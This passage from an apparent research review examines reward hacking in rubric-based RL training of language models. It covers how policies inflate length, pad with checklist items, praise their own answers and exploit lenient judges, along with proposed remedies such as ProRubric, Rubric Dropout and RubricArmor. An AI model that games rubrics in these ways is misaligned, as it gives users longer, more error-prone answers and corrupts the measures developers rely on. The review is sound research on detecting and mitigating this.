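| **All things to avoid** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was on criteria for safety warnings, which a policy can meet by adding the same sentence to nearly every answer. Rubrics are hard to balance because an expert can list the facts that a good answer about tetanus should contain, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or irrelevant.

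Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes went together by comparing checkpoints on the same prompt. Pooling all prompts hides the pattern, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors. Answers that satisfied more of the criteria for things to include tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Satisfying more of the criteria for things to avoid was unrelated to length.

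The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the rubric score (−0.01). If an answer grows from 20 claims with 2 false to 50 claims with 5 false, the error rate stays at 10%, but the reader sees three more false claims. This pattern is more consistent with a policy that writes more at about the same accuracy than with one that has learned to make things up.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the preferences, ratings and growth in length directly. They acknowledge that they have only correlational evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused these results. They didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, and they trained only once in each setting.

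### The case against adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it mainly to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps without a KL penalty, using three random seeds. They then scored the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. The first set, which they call coverage, contains the criteria specific to each conversation. The second, appropriateness, contains 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

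Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to an average of 26.0. It fell with all three seeds, to 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One criterion was that the emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

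Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. By this measure, stopping early would help much less than in the experiments with weak judges, where quality improved for about 200 steps before it declined.

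The researchers explain that a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. In the tetanus example, an answer that meets every criterion except recommending a booster scores 7/12, the same as the short, correct answer. A small model can name a bacterium far more reliably than it can make a clinical decision, so it can earn points more easily by adding background facts.

They tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Merely rewording an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so neither the deletion nor the added test had a clear effect.

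### Grouping the criteria

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that correspond to stages of care, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then marks each group as pass or fail. The reward is still a weighted share, now of the groups that pass, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

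If the tetanus rubric puts the booster and the washing advice in one group with a weight of 7, the washing advice earns nothing unless the answer also recommends the booster. An answer without the booster therefore scores at most 5/12, while the short answer still scores 7/12. However, the long answer keeps its perfect score unless a failure condition covers the false claim.

The researchers trained policies with several versions of the reward. Except for the untrained model, each score below is an average over three seeds:

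| Reward (4-billion-parameter policy) | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
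| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so how the scores are combined clearly matters. But the paper goes too far in concluding that the medical criteria are not to blame. The added criterion, which requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points with an ordinary weighted sum, almost as many as grouping did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it overlaps with what the consensus criteria measure. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that something was missing from the rubrics.

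The role of length is also less settled than the paper suggests. Halving the length limit barely changed appropriateness, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group provides better evidence. Its answers averaged 11,500 characters, about as long as the weighted-sum policy's, and scored 36.3 on appropriateness. So how the reward combines the criteria matters even when length is about equal.

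ProRubric reduces the drop in appropriateness but doesn't prevent it. At 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a policy can still gain by writing more. In a blind comparison with the untrained model at 4 billion parameters, the ProRubric policy usually won when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and usually lost when GPT-5.6-luna was.

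The 4-billion-parameter model did better on both HealthBench measures with ordinary supervised training on example answers from the dataset that supplied the rubrics. Each answer was the highest-scoring of six samples. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam where ProRubric barely changed the score. Choosing examples with a rubric didn't cause the collapse that came from hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on the same kind of score.

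### Do these judges measure quality?

Someone could object that judges without a rubric have their own biases, so these studies have only replaced one imperfect measure with another. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions make this a serious concern. They tell the judge to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The factual correctness scale is also based on the number of errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. A longer answer with the same error rate can get a lower rating, so the policy could have lost 0.85 points without becoming less accurate per claim. Patients may still be right to prefer the answer with fewer false statements, but the rating doesn't show that the policy has lost medical knowledge.

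Judges also disagree about how much completeness is worth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that on science answers, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs with a clear winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. In a separate check for unnecessary material, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed at most 1% of the trained policy's answers that it had preferred, so it had detected the padding but apparently judged the extra content worth the length. In creative and practical writing, both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time, so they aren't simply biased against rubric training.

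The size of the medical decline also depends on the judge. The weighted-sum policy lost 28.1 points on the consensus criteria when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 when graded by GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 when graded by a model from the same family as the training judge.

The best evidence that the trained policy improved is its HealthBench score, which rose by about half in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run. The policy had evidently learned to include more of what physicians want in an answer. That is a real gain, especially for a small model that initially left out most of it.

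But HealthBench shares some of the training rubrics' weaknesses. Things to include make up 76.1% of its weight and things to avoid 22.5%, which is more balanced than the training rubrics but still favors long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, notes that HealthBench scores can be sensitive to length and reports adjusted scores that subtract points for each character beyond 2,000. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a similar adjustment of 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced one medical model's gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy rose from 21.2 to 30.8 in a second scoring of HealthBench, while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The *MeditronFO* adjustment would reduce that gain from 9.6 points to about 5.5.

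*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows that the policy improved on physicians' criteria for particular conversations but got worse on their consensus criteria, although the same model judged both. The overall HealthBench score can therefore rise even as answers get worse at making the right decision clear.

The rubric-free ratings were also less negative on HealthBench's conversations than on the training dataset's prompts. The trained policy gained 0.84 points on completeness and lost 0.42 on factual correctness, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24. The judges reached a clear verdict both with and without the rubric in 718 conversations. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 407 of these (57%). The trained policy clearly became wordier and made more false claims, but whether its answers became worse overall depends on the prompts and on how much a reader values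 completeness.

### What human readers would add

Human comparisons of the trained and untrained models' answers could settle much of this dispute, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor the ProRubric researchers collected them. Both teams used human labels only to check their judges. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 among physicians themselves. On the criteria for complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. This weaker agreement is a concern because the trained policy writes nearly 12,000 characters.

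Two other studies used human raters, and both groups preferred the trained policy. In Goel and colleagues' study, machine learning experts thought the trained model's research plans addressed the requirements better in 77.1% of comparisons and were more thorough in 72.5%, but found them less clear and less feasible. That resembles the trade-off in the medical ratings, except that these experts thought the gains outweighed the losses. The word limit and the early checkpoint also gave clarity and feasibility less chance to decline.

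In a small blind comparison by Weng and colleagues, human annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the untrained model on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. The annotators weren't experts, and the researchers treat the result as a diagnostic check. Readers without medical training might not notice a false claim about a vaccine and might take a long answer as a sign of care.

Physicians could mark each false claim in a medical answer and judge whether it might cause harm, which would replace the disputed ratings of factual correctness. Ordinary readers could say what they would do next after reading the answer. If parents who read the 10,890-character answer about a baby's fever are slower to seek urgent care than those who read a short one, the extra material has made the answer worse, whatever its rubric score.

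## Changing the rubric or its scoring to slow reward hacking

Kimi K2's developers tried to keep the judge up to date with the policy. Most later proposals leave the judge alone and change the criteria or how the judge's verdicts become a reward. Policies trained on fixed rubrics with a weak judge peaked after 200 to 240 steps and then got worse, so a test that stops earlier can't show whether a fix prevents the decline. For most of the methods below, no comparison clearly runs past that point.

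### Scoring answers on a random part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues ran their 600-step experiments to test Rubric Dropout. It is named after dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any single part. At every step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary then earns credit for "well-organized" only on the steps that include that criterion. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

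All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria, and two answers each meet only the first two. Scoring one answer on the first two criteria and the other on the last two would give rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy would learn to prefer one of two equally good answers. With a shared subset, it also doesn't matter whether scores are divided by the weight of the subset or of the whole rubric, because the choice scales every reward in the group by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

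On average, dropout favors the same answers as the full rubric. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO's division, removing a share f of the criteria multiplies an answer's expected advantage by 1 − f. It also adds noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + … + w_K²δ_K²)

Here w_k is a criterion's weight, and δ_k is the difference between the verdict on the answer for that criterion (0 or 1) and the group's average. The noise is largest when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. With f at 0.5, a lead of 6 points from a single criterion has a standard deviation of 3. If six criteria contribute 1 point each, the standard deviation is 1.2. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established explanation.

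Because of GRPO's division, dropout should also weaken any lesson that rests on a single verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong, and this matters late in training. In the earlier example, 15 of 16 answers meet all 30 criteria and the other misses one. With 50% dropout, the missed criterion is absent about half the time. All 16 answers then get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The rest of the time, the answer that missed it gets its usual penalty, so the verdict's average effect is halved. If the answers differ on ten criteria, some of the ten will almost always remain, and the division restores the update to full size. Dropout doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, though, and a mistake that affects many criteria at once keeps most of its influence.

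The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

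Late science scores were higher with dropout in all six comparisons. For the 8B policy, the decline from the peak to step 600 shrank from 21.5 points without dropout to 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The peak rose only slightly, from 67.5% without dropout to 69.4% with 30% and 69.8% with 50%. At step 600, the 50% run led the run without dropout by about 7 points, about 2 from its higher peak and 5 from its smaller decline.

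Still, about three quarters of the decline remained, and the policy continued to exploit the training judge, though less. At step 600, the training judge credited 34.7% of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 43.4% without dropout.

The medical evidence is weak. The largest medical gain, 3 points for the 4B policy with 50% dropout, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The 8B policy's late medical scores ranged from 27.7% to 30.1% across dropout rates from 20% to 60%. That range is narrower than the difference between the original 4B run and its repeat, so the scores don't show which rate is best.

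Yang and colleagues also extended the 8B runs without dropout and with 50% dropout to two epochs, or about 920 steps. Dropout kept its lead in both subjects, so it is less likely that the method only delays the same collapse by a few hundred steps. However, dropout only slows the decline and does not prevent it.

They also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives extra weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. With POW3R, the 8B medical policy's late score was 27.0%, slightly lower than without any intervention, and the policy had the largest share of over-credited criteria in the medical experiments. The researchers suggest that POW3R may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit, but this was a single run of a simplified version.

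### Removing near-duplicate criteria together

Rubrics often reward the same content several times. One medical rubric in the training data concerns the typical age for nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury in small children. One criterion requires the answer to link the risk to loose ligaments and skeletal development, another requires it to explain why the injury becomes unlikely in older children, a third requires a numbered list of anatomical factors, and a fourth requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being removed at each training step, all four are removed on only about 6% of steps, and a paragraph about ligaments still earns reward on the rest.

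Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes each group as a unit. In the example, that would remove all four criteria about half the time. Overlap between criteria weakens ordinary dropout in practice. Ordinary 50% dropout removed only about 20% of the variation in reward when the researchers replayed it on saved science answers.

The published comparisons favor block dropout over ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three policy sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest lead, for the 4B medical policy, is uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained that policy twice with each method and compared the later runs, in which block dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2% to 25.1%. Averaging both runs reduces block dropout's lead to about 0.9 points. The other five comparisons each rest on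 one run per method.

### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Dropout can only use criteria that someone wrote before training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new ones at every step. The current policy and a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, each answer the prompt several times. OpenAI's o3-mini then reads eight pairs of answers, one from each model, and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking. It turns these into criteria with positive weights. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria join the human-written list, which averages 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones.

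In one example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about acidic conditions therefore scores as well as a focused one. Comparing the two answers can reveal the padding, as well as useful details that the rubric's author didn't think of.

Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that the existing criteria belong in an ideal rubric. An irrelevant new criterion could make the error larger. In one published sample, the question asks how to make a particular compound from glyoxal, but several criteria listed for one version of the method concern the protection of human neurons. This may only be a mistake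 in the figure, but criteria like these would penalize good answers if they entered the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and expert prompts separately. The first three columns below come from the general prompts and the last from the expert ones:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
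| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With new criteria (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria (previous policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Training on human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but didn't improve the length-adjusted rate. The new criteria added as much as 8.6 points before the adjustment and 2.4 to 3.5 after it, so they seem to have improved responses in ways other than length, though by much less than the unadjusted gain.

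These experiments provide little evidence about long training. Each run lasted three epochs, totaling only 4,500 general prompts or about 5,600 expert prompts. In the two studies of fixed rubrics, quality peaked after roughly 12,800 and 25,600 prompts. The comparison is rough, partly because Rezaei and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of the dropout study. The researchers scored the policies ten times per epoch, but they used GPT-4.1-mini, which also supplied the training reward. They ran the independent benchmarks only on the finished policies.

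### A longer test with search

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics that change during training, over a much longer run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question on the web and write a report with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 searched for each question and wrote initial criteria from the results. These criteria stayed in place throughout the run. At every step, GPT-4.1 also compared the model's latest answers and the material the model had found, then wrote criteria for new strengths and common faults. For example, a negative criterion could penalize copying passages word for word to improve the citation score.

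To keep the list from growing indefinitely, DR Tulu deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score after each round. It then ranks the rest by how much their scores vary and keeps the top ones, up to a limit. POW3R also favors criteria on which answers differ, but DR Tulu got good results, possibly because it keeps adding criteria aimed at the policy's current faults, while POW3R can only shift weight within a fixed list.

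In a small experiment, researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey of a research field. The rubric started with only one criterion, that the answer name the field's first paper. The model sometimes wrote Python code instead of a survey, and nothing in the fixed rubric discouraged this. When the rubric was allowed to change, GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and the model wrote such code less often.

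In the main comparison, over 2,500 steps, the policy trained with changing rubrics did better than one trained with only the initial criteria. Its lead grew during training to as much as 2 points, averaged over HealthBench and two research benchmarks. These benchmarks use their own rubrics, so the result is good evidence that new criteria can keep helping in a long run.

The policy with fixed criteria was at most about 2 points behind after 2,500 steps, so it can't have collapsed nearly as badly as the policy in the dropout study. On ResearchQA, which the two studies scored with different judges, the undefended 8B science policy declined steeply after its peak, while the DR Tulu model rose from 68.5 after supervised training to 75.7 at the end of reinforcement learning.

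Several things could explain why DR Tulu's fixed criteria held up better. The policy had first learned from about 16,000 examples, most written by GPT-5. It could look up facts, and its reward also covered format, searching and, for the first 650 steps, citations. The criteria were also more specific. Of those written after a search, 56% stated a particular fact to include, compared with 22% of those written without a search. An answer that only loosely matches a criterion is less likely to satisfy it if it names a particular benchmark than if it says "discuss benchmarks". Shao and colleagues didn't test all of these factors separately over the full run.

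They did compare three kinds of fixed rubric for 500 steps, starting from an earlier version of the supervised model:

| Fixed rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all prompts | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
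| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Some benchmark scores fell, which the averages don't show. Every version improved a lot on ScholarQA, which tests summaries of scientific literature, but got worse on ResearchQA. The first two versions also got worse on HealthBench and DeepResearchBench. Criteria written after a search avoided most of these losses. The runs used only questions about scientific literature, so the narrow training data may partly explain the losses.

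Longer training helped the main model, whose average over the four benchmarks in the table rose from 53.9 after supervised training to 59.6 after 1,000 steps and 65.6 in the final model. Some scores that looked flat at first improved later, so stopping too soon can miss gains. Much of the later gain came from HealthBench, where the score rose from 42.2 to 52.8, and that benchmark can reward longer answers.

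The method doesn't need a judge stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the new criteria and judged the answers, the average score reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, only 1.3 points below the version with GPT models. But 1,000 steps may be too few to show whether the weaker judge eventually causes a decline.

Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run. When criteria change, the same answer can score differently from one step to the next, which makes training reward an especially poor measure of progress. For this reason, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Engine* that a reward should stay fixed while an agent trains against it and change only between rounds.

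Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, also change criteria between rounds, but they improve the software around a model, not its parameters. This software, called a harness, includes the model's instructions, tools and memory. After each round, a language model looks for weaknesses that recur across failed tasks and writes criteria for them. A criterion becomes dormant when its problem disappears and active again if the problem returns. Reactivating criteria would help with Baichuan-M3's approach, where retiring a criterion could let an old fault return.

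The method also has an outside check, which accepts a change to the harness only if scores on a separate set of tasks rise by more than a fixed threshold. With one of the two models tested, the success rate on new tasks reached 53.7%, against 49.2% for the best competing method. This is encouraging for agents, but it doesn't show that the same criteria would control a policy whose parameters are changing. Habits learned through reinforcement learning are much harder to inspect and undo than instructions and tools.

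### Rules against known tricks

A simpler response is to identify a trick in one run and write a rule against it for the next. According to Rezaei and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which introduced the Rubicon method, found that policies learn to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Kimi K2's rule on justification also targets self-praise. RIFL, from the *AdvancedIF* paper (2025), extends the idea by adding a fixed set of negative criteria for known faults to the rubric.

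Rezaei and colleagues tested a related approach by adding the same general requirements to every human-written rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues had used these requirements to stop policies from describing an answer instead of giving one. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4 to 44.4, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.0 to 30.3. Arena-Hard rose from 52.4 to 53.8. One would expect these changes if the requirements discouraged padding. On the length-adjusted win rate, the requirements did about as well as the new criteria based on the previous policy, but the criteria written during training did better on the other three measures in the table above.

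Fixed rules take little compute, and developers can apply them to every prompt. But a developer may not learn that a rule is needed until late in training. In the experiments with planted biases, self-praise became a problem only after more than 450 steps, so a developer who collected examples of hacking from a 200-step run would have no reason to write a rule against it. The rule also has to cover the many ways a policy can praise its own answer.

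### Sharper criteria for the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues instead that a rubric's mistakes matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because training makes those answers more common.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers score 0.3, 9% score 0.6 and 1% score 0.9. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, full optimization multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/0.1) and then rescales. The top group grows from 1% of answers to about 60%, while the bottom group shrinks from 90% to 13%. If half the top answers have a serious hidden fault, about 30% of the trained policy's answers will have it. The same fault rate in the bottom group would affect far fewer answers.

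One remedy for reward hacking is to compare several strong answers and write criteria that separate the best from the merely good. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 74.0% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 40.0% when trained with the sharper rubrics and 32.9% with the direct ones, but adjusting for length narrowed the gap to 31.9% versus 30.2%.

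Sharper criteria add distinctions the rubric lacked, but the judge may still misapply them. The training also lasted only about 47 steps, too short to test the method's main claim. If errors among the best answers cause overoptimization, the method should help most late in training, when most answers score highly.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* proposes a method, RubricArmor, that tries to find loopholes in a rubric before the policy can. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious fault, and the judge grades it. If the answer passes every criterion and a separate check confirms that the fault is real and serious, the method revises the rubric. It accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times,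 stopping early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location, so the same answer fails.

This method catches both missing and vague criteria. Because the training judge grades the attacks, the method can also find wording that the judge scores too leniently. The repairs do more than lengthen the rubrics; on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

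The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail*. Both halves of the attack contributed. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model described possible faults without writing a bad answer, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that passed the rubric but didn't try to include a fault.

In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, although many of its leads over *Chasing the Tail* were small. For the 7B policy, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 33.6% with RubricArmor, 31.9% with *Chasing the Tail* and 28.9% before training. The policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, even though the training questions came from general conversations. The 7B policy's average there rose from 28.9 to 32.2.

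*Rubric Armor* uses one language model as the attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so if the model doesn't recognize a false medical claim, it won't repair the rubric to catch it. The attacker may also miss strategies that emerge only after hundreds of updates, and each policy trained for only about 47 steps (2,000 prompts for three epochs in batches of 128). The paper presents its length-controlled results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. That is a fair reading for short training, but nobody has yet shown that a repaired rubric resists reward hacking for longer than an ordinary one.

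### Paying for the rubric only when the answer is correct

If a question has a known answer, developers can give rubric reward only to responses that get it right. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that require a chain of facts from up to 128,000 tokens of documents. A language model judges whether the final answer matches the known one. The rubric lists the people, places and other entities along the correct chain, and the rubric score is the share of these that appear in the response. This rubric is much narrower than one for medical advice.

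For a correct answer, the reward is

0.7 + 0.3 × (the response's entity score / the highest entity score in its group)

An incorrect answer gets zero, however many entities it names. Suppose the best response in a group names all eight entities. A correct answer that names four of them gets 0.85. Without the correctness condition, an incorrect answer that names all eight would get 0.3, and a policy could earn points by copying names from the documents. But if every response to a hard question is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

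With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the researchers compared several rewards on five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.3 |
| Correct answers only, no entity score | 53.7 |
| Entity score for every response | 57.1 |
| Entity score for correct responses only | 59.0 |

Adding the entity score without the condition produced most of the improvement. The condition added another 1.9 points. It helped most on two difficult benchmarks, by about 5 points each, but lowered the score on a third.

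Lin and colleagues say that the policy trained without the condition was learning to list entities from the documents. Their training curves don't fit that explanation very well, because this policy had lower entity scores than the one trained with the condition, and listing entities should have made them higher. Its total reward ended higher because incorrect answers could also earn points. The condition clearly improved the results, but it is less clear that it did so by preventing reward hacking.

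With the correctness condition in place, many responses also grew so long that, around step 120, they reached the 32,000-token limit before giving a final answer and earned no reward. This led the policy to write shorter responses, but their length later began to climb again. Together, the limit and the correctness condition penalize the worst cases but don't remove the incentive to mention more entities.

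These runs lasted 200 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the best one, which would hide any late decline. The method also can't work directly for open-ended requests that have no known answer. The nearest substitute is ProRubric's rule that a serious fault makes a whole group of criteria fail, but that rule depends on a language model's judgment.

### Run lengths and late results

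The table shows fixed general requirements as Rezaei and colleagues tested them, and *Chasing the Tail* as a baseline in the *Rubric Armor* experiments. Step counts marked "about" are calculated from the published settings. For the three-epoch runs by Rezaei and colleagues, the count depends on whether the stated batch size of 96 refers to prompts or answers.

| Method | Run length | Independent measure | Late-training result |
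|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | 600 steps; two 8B pairs extended to about 920 | Stronger judge on other prompts and rubrics, every 20 steps | Smaller decline in science; medical benefit uncertain |
| Block dropout | 600 steps | Same as Rubric Dropout | Usually better than ordinary dropout; mostly single runs |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Three epochs; about 47–58 or 750–930 steps | Public benchmarks for finished policies | None on an independent measure |
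| DR Tulu's changing rubrics | 2,500 steps in the comparison with fixed rubrics | Three benchmarks during training | Lead over fixed rubrics grew to as much as 2 points |
| *When the Critic Falls Behind* | Repeated changes to the harness; no policy training | New tasks | Doesn't apply to policy training |
| Fixed general requirements | Same as Online Rubrics Elicitation | Public benchmarks for finished policies | None on an independent measure |
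| *Chasing the Tail* | About 47 steps | Public benchmarks for finished policies | None |
| RubricArmor | About 47 steps | Public benchmarks, including HealthBench-Hard | None |
| LongTraceRL | 200 steps | Five benchmarks at the best checkpoint | None |
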